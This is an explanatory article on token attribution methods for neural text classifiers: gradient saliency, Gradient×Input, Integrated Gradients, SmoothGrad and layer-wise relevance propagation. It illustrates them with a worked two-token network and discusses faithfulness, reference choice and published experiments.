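# Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation for text classifiers: how they work, how faithful they are and how stable

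## Token importance in text classifiers

Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for estimating how much each word of a text mattered to a neural text classifier's output. A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or one of twenty topics for a newsgroup post. Both methods are meant to identify which words drove a particular decision, which cannot be determined from the classifier's accuracy on a test set.

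Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored pixels by the derivative of a class score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to words in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) brought LRP to text. The two methods can give quite different scores for the same text and network. Neither is necessarily wrong, because "how much a word mattered" has more than one meaning.

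### From tokens to logits

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces. Each token then gets an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it at the network's input. A single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name.

Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce a hidden value. A common choice of function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer combines hidden values into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum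 of all the exponentials.

Arras and colleagues classified newsgroup posts by cutting each one to 400 tokens and representing each token as an embedding of 300 numbers, so one post enters the network as 120,000 numbers. Their best version, a convolutional network, applies 800 filters to every pair of neighbouring tokens, passes the results through ReLU, and keeps only each filter's largest value across the post. A final layer turns those 800 values into 20 logits. The network classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. Recurrent classifiers instead process the tokens in order and update a running vector, while transformers mix information between positions through attention, but both also produce logits.

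The same steps fit in a network small enough to compute by hand. Its text has two tokens, "great" and "slow", with one-number embeddings x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. There are two hidden units and one output, the score f for the class "positive":

- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) = ReLU(4 − 1) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2) = ReLU(−2 + 3) = 1
- f = h1 − 2·h2 = 3 − 2 = 1

The unit h1 counts towards a positive classification and h2 counts against it. "Great" raises h1 and lowers h2, and "slow" does the reverse. The computation from embeddings to output is called the forward pass.

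### The backward pass and the relevance map

A backward pass runs through the same connections as the forward pass, but in reverse. It starts from one output number and computes a value for every unit, layer by layer, down to the embeddings.

Backpropagation computes derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes per unit of change in each input number. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative as a sum over paths from an input number to the output. Each path contributes the product of all the weights and all the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where it is negative, so paths through a unit at zero contribute nothing. Backpropagation gets the same result layer by layer, without listing the paths. Gradient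 saliency uses these derivatives directly, whereas LRP sends shares of the output score back through the same connections. Both methods need about one forward and one backward pass, however long the text.

The input layer receives one score for every embedding dimension of every token, which comes to 120,000 scores for a newsgroup post. Li and colleagues plotted such scores as a grid, with a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 embedding dimensions. Most later work pools them into one score per token. The full set of token scores for one input is called the relevance map and is usually shown as text with coloured words.

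*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three ways to pool derivatives: their L2 norm (the length of the vector they form), their sum, and their dot product with the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the L2 norm with the mean, which ranks tokens the same way as the sum because all embeddings have the same number of dimensions. For LRP, Arras and colleagues use the sum.

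How the scores of a token's embedding dimensions are combined can decide how important the token looks. Suppose a token has three dimensions, with scores of 3, −3 and 0.5. Their sum is 0.5, which makes the token look negligible, but their L2 norm is about 4.3, which may make it the highest-scoring token in the text. The norm also discards the sign, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that, for derivatives, the L2 norm measures how sensitive the model is to a token, while the dot product with the embedding estimates the token's effect on the prediction.

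### Why explain the logit

The backward pass starts from a single number, usually the logit of one class. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defines the explained function this way for any model with several classes.

The argument for explaining a class's logit rather than its probability is that softmax makes each probability depend on the logits of all the classes. For example, a review with logits of 3 for "positive", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "negative" has a "positive" probability of 84%. If deleting a word raises the "neutral" logit to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "positive" falls to 49%, although the network's evidence for that class has not changed. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) makes this point about explanations of images. Simonyan and colleagues had given much the same reason for generating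 images that maximise a class's score rather than its probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

One objection to computing attributions from logits is that the maps can change when the model's probabilities don't. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the input, it changes the logits' derivatives and any map computed from them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters an image classifier in this way and gets nearly the same heatmap for every class, although the probabilities are identical to the original model's. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) concludes that gradients of the probabilities best capture an input's effect on a class.

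A logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits. One solution is to explain the difference between two logits, which cancels any shift they share. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP in large language models to explain the logit of a target token minus that of a contrasting token. A two-class model with a single output score, such as the small network, avoids the problem because that score determines both probabilities.

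### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Someone who asks how much "great" mattered could want to know any of three things:

- **Sensitivity**: how strongly the output would react to a small change in the token's embedding.
- **Contribution**: how much of the output's actual value the token accounts for.
- **Removal**: how the output would change if the token were absent.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to separate sensitivity from contribution. Capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the sum in investment A plus 10 times the sum in investment B. The outcome is far more sensitive to B, because an extra dollar there adds nearly ten times as much as it would in A. But if an investor puts $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, A contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and B contributes only $10,000. For image classifiers, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural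 Networks* (2017) draws the same distinction between what makes an image more or less a car and what makes it a car.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that no single saliency map can both show how sensitive the output is to each input and account for the whole output. A linear model with D inputs, for example, is defined by D + 1 numbers (D weights and a bias), and a map with only D scores cannot represent all of them.

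Sensitivity scores can be low for the words that decide a real classifier's output. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The derivatives were large for the second clause and close to zero for "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly rated the sentence very negative, and it confidently rated the second clause alone positive, so the first clause had decided the outcome.

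Removal is the most direct of the three to measure. The leave-one-out score of a token is the output for the full text minus the output without that token. A positive score means that the token supported the class. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the idea to words, embedding dimensions and hidden units, and also looks for cases where erasing something improves the decision. Papers differ in which output they measure. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses the classifier's confidence, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the log-probability of a language model's response with part of its context removed.

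In the small network, removing a token means setting its embedding to zero:

| Input | h1 | h2 | f | Drop in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" and "slow" | 3 | 1 | 1 | – |
| without "great" | 0 | 3 | −6 | 7 |
| without "slow" | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| without both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leave-one-out score is 7 for "great" and −3 for "slow". "Great" scores so high because removing it lowers the output through both h1 and h2. The output loses the 3 from h1, and h2, which "great" had suppressed, rises from 1 to 3 and lowers the output by another 4.

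The two scores add up to 4, but removing both tokens lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0. Leave-one-out scores therefore do not divide the output among the tokens. "Great" adds 7 to the output next to "slow" but only 4 on its own, and no single number can express both. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that scores from leave-one-out and four backward-pass methods, including LRP with its basic rule, match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

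When tokens interact, their individual contributions depend on the convention used to divide their joint effect. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input. It correctly attributes half the output to each input when the reference is (0, 0), and all of it to the second input when the reference is (1, 0).

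The effect of removing a token also depends on how it is removed. Bastings and Filippova distinguish zeroing a token's embedding from leaving the token out. The two are equivalent in the small network, but in a transformer, omitting a token shifts the positions of those after it. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) finds that this disturbs the attention between the remaining tokens more than replacing the token with a placeholder for unknown words does. A text with a token removed may also be unlike anything in the training data. This seems to be a minor problem for single tokens, since in *Double Trouble* (2021) deleting one token lowered classifiers' accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points on three datasets. Accuracy is a coarse check, though, because a score can change considerably without changing the predicted label.

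Computation is the more practical limit. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full text and one more for each token, so a 400-token post takes 401 passes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A relevance map can look convincing even when it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will believe it.

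Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility with two extremes. One is a printout of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. The other is a list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, which would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. They add that an implausible map may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the model works in an odd way.

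In the newsgroup experiments, a faithful relevance map exposed a flaw in a classifier. Besides the neural network, Arras and colleagues trained a linear classifier on word frequencies, which was about as accurate, at 80.10%. Its most relevant words for the space topic included the name "henry", an absurd explanation of why a post is about space. The map was still exact, because in a linear model each word's share of the score is its weight times its value, plus a small share of the bias. The classifier had learned from posts in which 79% of the occurrences of "henry" fell under the space topic.

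Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also rule out using human-provided correct labels, since a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A measured benefit to users is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the maps contain no information about how the model works.

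It is less clear what should replace human judgement. According to Lyu and colleagues, the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run, with results that often conflict. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any map to fail on some inputs, because a map is an approximation and loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, than keep using counterexamples to show that methods are not perfectly faithful.

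## Gradient saliency: how strongly the output reacts to a token

Gradient saliency starts from the derivatives of the explained logit f with respect to a token's embedding e. Together they form the token's gradient g, a vector as long as e. Three common scores follow from it:

- **Gradient norm**: ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)
- **Squared gradient norm**: ‖g‖² = g₁² + g₂² + …
- **Gradient×Input**: g·e = g₁·e₁ + g₂·e₂ + …

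All three cost one forward and one backward pass per text.

### Gradients on text, from 2014 to BERT

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, used gradients to pick out the most telling sentences in film reviews. Their convolutional network builds a vector for each sentence, then combines these into one for the whole review. They differentiated the loss (the error that training minimises) rather than a logit, computing the loss as if the network's prediction were wrong. They then ranked the sentences by the absolute value of gradient times embedding.

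To check the ranking, they trained a separate word-based classifier on full reviews. It classified 83.04% of the test reviews correctly when given the full text, 82.84% when given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, and 73.20% when given a random fifth. This suggests that the top-ranked sentences carried the reviewer's opinion. It is weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, because the test used a different model.

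Li and colleagues justified using derivatives with a linear approximation. Near the actual embeddings, f is roughly g·e plus a constant, so the derivatives act like the weights of a linear model. They used the absolute values of the derivatives as saliency scores. For "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in all three of their recurrent networks. They explained the score of the correct class, so the saliency map of a misclassified sentence is for a class the network did not choose.

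*Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) applied the same method to requests on Wikipedia. In one polite request, "help" scored far higher than "please" or "could you". The paper suggests that asking for help reduces social distance. That explanation is reasonable, but the saliency map isn't enough to confirm it.

The gradient norm can also expose a shortcut. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, studied a film-review classifier built on BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. They grouped 2,500 reviews that the model had rated negative by their highest-scoring tokens. In one small group, those tokens were mostly digits and slashes from ratings such as "3 / 10", which directly indicate a review's sentiment. About 98% of the reviews in this group contained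 a numerical rating, and the group held half of the 245 such reviews in the sample.

### Gradients in the two-token network

The small network from the previous section has h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2) and f = h1 − 2·h2, with "great" at x1 = 2 and "slow" at x2 = 1. Both hidden units are active, so both ReLUs have slope 1. The derivative for "great" is the sum of 2·1 = 2 through h1 and (−1)·(−2) = 2 through h2, which is 4. The derivative for "slow" is the sum of (−1)·1 = −1 through h1 and 3·(−2) = −6 through h2, which is −7.

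| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Squared gradient | Gradient×Input | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| "slow" | 1 | −7 | 49 | −7 | −3 |
| Sum | | | 65 | 1 | 4 |

The squared gradient ranks "slow" first and Gradient×Input ranks "great" first, because the squared gradient measures sensitivity and Gradient×Input estimates contribution. Moving "slow" from 1 to 0.9 raises f by 0.7, while moving "great" by the same amount changes f by only 0.4. Someone who wants to alter the output with the smallest possible change to the input would therefore start with "slow". Ancona and colleagues give adversarial examples as the practical use of sensitivity scores. These are inputs altered very slightly to change the prediction drastically.

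The squared gradient has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. In a newsgroup post about space, LRP scored the word "ride" as strong evidence against every class they examined except motorcycles, while the squared gradient marked it only as mildly important. They chose the square over the plain norm because the token scores then sum to the squared length of the whole text's gradient. But that total has no direct relation to the evidence for the class. In the small network, for example, it is 65, while f is 1.

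The sign of the raw gradient does not solve this. The derivative of −7 means that raising the embedding of "slow" lowers f, but if the embedding were −1 and the derivative stayed the same, the token would contribute +7. In a real network, each token also has hundreds of derivatives with mixed signs. Multiplying each one by the matching embedding value and summing the products gives one signed number.

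The Gradient×Input scores add up exactly to f (8 − 7 = 1) because the small network has only ReLUs and no biases, so doubling both embeddings doubles the output. With biases, the sum generally differs from f.

### The hidden reference point

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe Gradient×Input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. For "great", the estimated drop is 8 and the true drop is 7. For "slow", the estimated drop is −7 but the true drop is −3, because h2 switches off when the embedding, which starts at 1, falls to 2/3. Below that point, the derivative is −1 instead of −7.

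Denil and colleagues derived the same product differently. They multiply each token's embedding by a variable, which is set to 1 because the token is present. The derivative of the output with respect to that variable is g·e. Setting the variable to 0 would make the embedding all zeros.

Gradient×Input therefore implicitly compares each token with the zero embedding. A zero reference can cause trouble even for images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted in the map, however much the classifier relies on it. Zero is harder to justify as a reference for text, because the zero embedding usually belongs to no word and nothing about the task makes it a natural way to represent the absence of a word.

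The small network shows how arbitrary the zero point is. Add 1 to both embeddings, so that "great" becomes 3 and "slow" becomes 2, and let biases compensate:

- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2 − 2)

The output for the text is still 1, and the derivatives are still 4 and −7, but Gradient×Input now gives 12 and −14. The score for "slow" is now larger in magnitude than the score for "great", and the two sum to −2. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this effect with two image classifiers that differ only by such a shift and have matching plain gradients but different Gradient×Input maps.

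Rescaling the embeddings, by contrast, changes the gradients but not Gradient×Input. Doubling every embedding and halving the first layer's weights also leaves the output unchanged, but the gradients halve to 2 and −3.5, while Gradient×Input stays at 8 and −7. Uniform rescaling keeps the tokens in the same order, but stretching only some embedding dimensions can change which token has the largest gradient norm.

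### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses an explicit reference input and averages the gradient along a path from that reference to the actual input, instead of taking the gradient at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, mainly to address saturation, where a token that mattered gets a gradient near zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes that multiplying the gradient by the input does not solve this problem.

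The user first chooses a reference embedding e′ for every token. All the tokens then move together in a straight line from their references to their actual embeddings, and the method computes gradients at m points along the way. A token's score is

(e − e′) · (average of g over the m points).

With a zero reference and a single step, integrated gradients is the same as Gradient×Input (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026). With enough steps, the scores sum to the output for the text minus the output for the reference, a property called completeness.

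In the original small network the gradient is the same at every point between zero and the text, so Integrated Gradients also gives 8 and −7. In the shifted network the gradient changes along the line from zero to the text, because h1 switches on a quarter of the way along and h2 two-thirds of the way. The gradient for "great" is 0, then 2, then 4, which averages about 2.17, and multiplying by the embedding of 3 gives 6.5. For "slow" the average is −2.75 and the score is −5.5. The scores again sum to 1, and "great" again ranks first. They still differ from 8 and −7 because the zero point has moved relative to the words. Using a reference of 1 for each token in the shifted network would recover the original scores exactly.

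So the choice of reference still matters. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero embedding is not a valid input for a text network, but they defend it as a reference because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. That argument is weaker for networks with fixed pretrained embeddings, such as the newsgroup network of Arras and colleagues.

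*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models that generate text left to right have never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. The paper's model learned to fill in masked tokens, so the paper uses the mask embedding as the reference. Bastings and Filippova also list repeated mask tokens as an option. Mask tokens suit BERT better than zeros do, although BERT's pretraining texts mostly contain a few masks among real words rather than masks alone.

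The straight-line path used by Integrated Gradients is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have equal values. Sarpong and Commey reply that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The choice matters, for example, for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients from zero assigns the whole output to the input of 1. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over both orders assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

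In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5% of the exact integral, but a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so 300 steps take more compute than leave-one-out on a 400-token post. Completeness gives the user a simple way to check the approximation, because scores that don't add up to the difference in output mean that more steps are needed.

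Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. It highlighted sensible triggers, such as "how many" for numbers, but also the name "charles" for yes/no questions, an accident of the training data. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so individual scores can still be unhelpful. Integrated Gradients did poorly when Ebert and colleagues used it to repeat their search for numerical ratings, a task where the gradient norm had succeeded.

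### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but around the input instead of along a path to a reference. Smilkov and colleagues found that an image classifier's derivatives could change sharply between images that look the same to a person. Their remedy is to make n copies of the input, add random noise to each, and average the gradients:

(1/n) · (sum of g over the n noisy copies).

SmoothGrad takes n backward passes, one for each noisy copy of the input. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports little visible change beyond 50 copies, and good results for most of its images with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

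In the small network, slight noise has no effect because the gradient stays at 4 and −7 until h2 switches off. Stronger noise switches h2 off in some copies, where the gradient is 2 and −1. If that happened in a quarter of them, the averages would be 3.5 and −5.5. These averages measure sensitivity over a neighbourhood of the input instead of at a single point. SmoothGrad can also average the maps of other methods, but this multiplies the computation. For example, 50 noisy copies with 20 steps of Integrated Gradients each require 1,000 backward passes.

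In the original SmoothGrad paper, Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on images. Lyu and colleagues stress that this tested how readable the maps are, not how faithful. A cleaner map is no improvement if the network's behaviour really is as irregular as the unsmoothed map.

### What differentiability demands

All these methods need derivatives, but tokens are discrete, so they differentiate with respect to the embeddings, which are vectors of continuous numbers. The derivative describes small changes to an embedding, and these lead to points that match no token. For example, lowering "slow" to 0.9 raises f by 0.7, but there may be no word at 0.9. Replacing one word with another is a large jump, and a small gradient does not guarantee that the jump will have a small effect. The tokenizer runs before the embedding step, so there is no gradient for individual letters either.

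The function from the embeddings to the logit must be differentiable almost everywhere. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined. In the small network, kinks occur only on the lines x2 = 2·x1 and x1 = 3·x2, and a random point in the plane has zero probability of falling on either line. Software returns a fixed slope there, usually 0. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers satisfy the condition that completeness requires. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several values, so it passes the whole gradient to that value and none to the others.

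Step functions do not give useful gradients. Suppose the small network returned only a label, 1 if f is above zero and 0 otherwise. Raising the embedding of "slow" from 1 would not change the label until the embedding reached 8/7. The derivative is undefined at that point and zero on either side of it, so every token would score zero. Argmax has the same problem because it returns the position of the highest logit, whereas max pooling returns a value that still varies with the input.

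Some classifiers first select a few tokens and then classify the text from those alone. This selection is a hard choice, meaning each token is either kept or dropped, so gradients reach the embeddings of the selected tokens but not the decision to select them. A word that caused its neighbour to be selected but was not selected itself would score zero. A developer can replace the hard choice with a smooth approximation, but the gradients are then those of the approximation.

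Users can't compute gradient saliency through an interface that returns only text, because they can't read the embeddings or run a backward pass. If the interface also returns a score, such as the log-probability of an answer, they can still mask or remove tokens one at a time and measure how the score changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lists not needing internal gradients as a feature of such methods.

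### Strengths and current use

Gradients are very easy to compute when the model's internals are accessible. Bastings and Filippova point out that it takes one line in a framework such as TensorFlow. Training already requires derivatives, so they are defined for every standard layer, and the user never has to decide how a particular kind of layer should pass importance backward. The remaining choices apply to the whole method: which output to explain, how to pool the embedding dimensions and, for the averaging methods, which reference to use, how many steps to take or how much noise to add.

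Gradients are also implementation invariant, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. If two identical units replaced h1 in the small network, each with half of h1's output weight, the gradients would still be 4 and −7. The chain rule guarantees this, because the derivative of the output with respect to the input doesn't depend on the intermediate steps used to compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this matters because training can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation should not depend on which weights it produced. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad is also implementation invariant.

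However, the guarantee covers functions of embeddings, not functions of text. The shifted network gives the same output as the original for both "great" and "slow", but its Gradient×Input scores differ.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys how researchers have since extended these methods from recurrent networks to BERT and then to models that generate text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compared Gradient×Input with other methods on six language models. According to *Matryoshka attribution*, researchers who study the internal mechanisms of such models rediscovered Gradient×Input and renamed it attribution patching. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) observes that the method is still restricted to a single output number. A classifier supplies that number directly, but for a generated answer the user has to choose it.

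## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing the output among the tokens

LRP divides the logit being explained, f, among the units of each layer, working back from the output to the embeddings. A unit's share of the logit is its relevance. The main requirement, called conservation, is that the relevance scores in every layer add up to f. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers.

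Conservation also applies to each unit. A unit splits its relevance into messages, one for each unit that feeds into it, and these messages must add up to the unit's relevance. A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from the layer above.

Many divisions satisfy these constraints, and Bach and colleagues point out that some are not meaningful. In the small network from the previous sections, f = h1 − 2·h2 = 3 − 2 = 1. Dividing f in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms would give 0.6 to h1 and 0.4 to h2. These shares add up to 1, but h2's share is positive even though h2 lowered the output. LRP therefore also needs propagation rules, which specify how each kind of layer divides its relevance.

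### The ε-rule

The basic propagation rule covers layers that compute weighted sums. Unit j receives a value aᵢ from each unit i below it, multiplies it by a weight wᵢⱼ, and adds a bias bⱼ. The ε-rule then works as follows:

- **Contribution of input i**: zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ
- **Total**: zⱼ = (sum of zᵢⱼ over all inputs) + bⱼ
- **Message from j to i**: R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Ignoring ε, the fraction is input i's share of the total, so an input that supplied half of the total gets half of the unit's relevance. Shares can be negative or exceed 100%. For example, if two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a total of 3, they get 133% and −33% of the relevance.

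Activation functions such as ReLU take one number and return one number, so the identity rule passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged. The function still affects relevance indirectly, because it determines the unit's output and therefore how much relevance the unit gets from the next layer. A ReLU that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it gets no relevance.

For max pooling, the winner-take-all rule gives all the relevance to the largest value. Bach and colleagues derive this rule as a limiting case of proportional shares. If the shares are proportional to the values raised to a power, the largest value's share approaches 100% as the power grows.

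### The two-token network, step by step

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, the value of f. h1 contributes 3 to f and h2 contributes −2, for a total of 1. With ε at zero, h1 gets 3/1 · 1 = 3 and h2 gets −2/1 · 1 = −2. The identity rule passes both values through the ReLUs unchanged.

Each hidden unit then divides its relevance between the tokens. The total of 3 at h1 consists of 4 from "great" and −1 from "slow". The total of 1 at h2 consists of −2 from "great" and 3 from "slow".

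| Unit | Relevance | Message to "great" | Message to "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 4/3 · 3 = 4 | −1/3 · 3 = −1 |
| h2 | −2 | −2/1 · (−2) = 4 | 3/1 · (−2) = −6 |
| Sum | 1 | 8 | −7 |

The relevance adds up to 1 at the output, in the hidden layer (3 − 2) and at the tokens (8 − 7). The scores are identical to those of Gradient×Input.

### Biases and the stabiliser

A unit's total includes its bias, which doesn't belong to any input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats the bias as an extra input with the constant value 1. The relevance assigned to this input stays there because nothing lies below it, so the token scores no longer add up to f. Arras and colleagues (2016) instead added an equal part of the bias to each contribution, so that its share of the relevance goes to the tokens.

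This choice can change which token looks most important. In the shifted version of the small network, the biases' share of the output is 3. If the biases keep it, "great" gets 12 and "slow" gets −14, as with Gradient×Input, and "slow" has the larger score in absolute value. If the tokens split it equally, "great" gets 13.5 and "slow" gets −12.5, and "great" has the larger score. In both cases, the shares add up to the output of 1.

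The stabiliser ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, which sum to 0.01. Without ε, the messages are 500 and −499. With ε = 0.01, they are 250 and −249.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance is lost. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* notes that ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory, and that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors.

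Published values of ε differ widely. Arras and colleagues used 0.01. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used 0.0000001 for other convolutional text classifiers, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1, which gave smoother scores. In the small network, an ε of 0.1 at both layers shrinks the scores from 8 and −7 to about 6.8 and −5.8. Their sum is still 0.99, so ε can change the scores noticeably even when their sum stays close to f.

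Arras and colleagues also divided the stabiliser equally among the inputs, which preserves the total relevance exactly. When ε is huge, all the relevance disappears under the original rule, whereas under theirs every input gets the same share.

### LRP on newsgroup posts

The convolutional newsgroup classifier of Arras and colleagues needs only the rules above. The backward pass starts from the logit of one class, with the relevance of the other 19 classes set to zero. The ε-rule divides that logit among the 800 pooled filter values. Winner-take-all then passes each filter's relevance to the pair of neighbouring tokens that produced its largest value, and the ε-rule divides that relevance among the pair's 600 embedding numbers.

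A token's score is the sum over its 300 embedding dimensions, so the token scores still add up to the logit. A token that is not in any winning pair gets exactly zero. Arras and colleagues attribute the sparse maps, which focus on a few words related to the topic, to max pooling.

They also explained the "space" logit for every test post and collected the highest-scoring words, which were "spacecraft" and "orbit". Some high-scoring words never occurred in the training posts. The network could still respond to a word such as "weightlessness" because it used pretrained embeddings, which encode similarities between words.

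Arras and colleagues also applied LRP to a model that isn't a neural network, their linear word-frequency classifier (a support vector machine). Word i gets a relevance of wᵢ·xᵢ + b/D, where b is the bias and D is the number of different known words in the post. A word gets the same score wherever it occurs in the post, and "weightlessness" gets none because it is missing from the model's vocabulary. The map even showed "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against the medicine class.

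The squared gradient of this model is wᵢ², which is the same for every post, whether or not the word occurs in it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the same objection for image features, on the grounds that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it.

The backward pass can also start from a hidden unit. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used this to show people which phrases activated each of the 30 filters in a convolutional classifier. In such a network, LRP traces each filter's activation back to the phrases that max pooling selected. Crowd workers judged whether each filter's phrases were relevant to the task, and the researchers disabled the filters judged irrelevant. In a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, a measure of the gender gap in false negatives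 fell from 0.338 to 0.149, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5%.

### What negative relevance means

A token with negative relevance lowered the explained logit. In the small network, "slow" gets −1 for reducing h1 and −6 for raising h2. "Great" gets +4 through h2 because it lowers h2.

The sign of a word's relevance depends on which class the backward pass starts from. In the space post that Arras and colleagues examined, "ride" therefore had negative relevance for the other classes but not for motorcycles. The squared gradient has no sign, so a reader could easily mistake its mild highlight on "ride" for weak support. When the researchers deleted the words with the most negative LRP scores from misclassified posts, accuracy rose, which suggests that those words had counted against the correct class.

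Calling negative relevance "evidence against the class" is still a simplification when there are many classes. Bach and colleagues assume a score with a decision threshold at zero, but the logits of a twenty-class model have no such threshold. A word that lowers the "space" logit by 1 and all the other logits by 2 has negative relevance for space, yet it raises the probability the model assigns to space.

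### Why the ε-rule can give the same scores as Gradient×Input

LRP's procedure does not use gradients, as *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) stresses, but its scores can still match those of a gradient method. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks the ε-rule gives exactly the Gradient×Input scores as ε goes to zero, provided the denominators include the biases.

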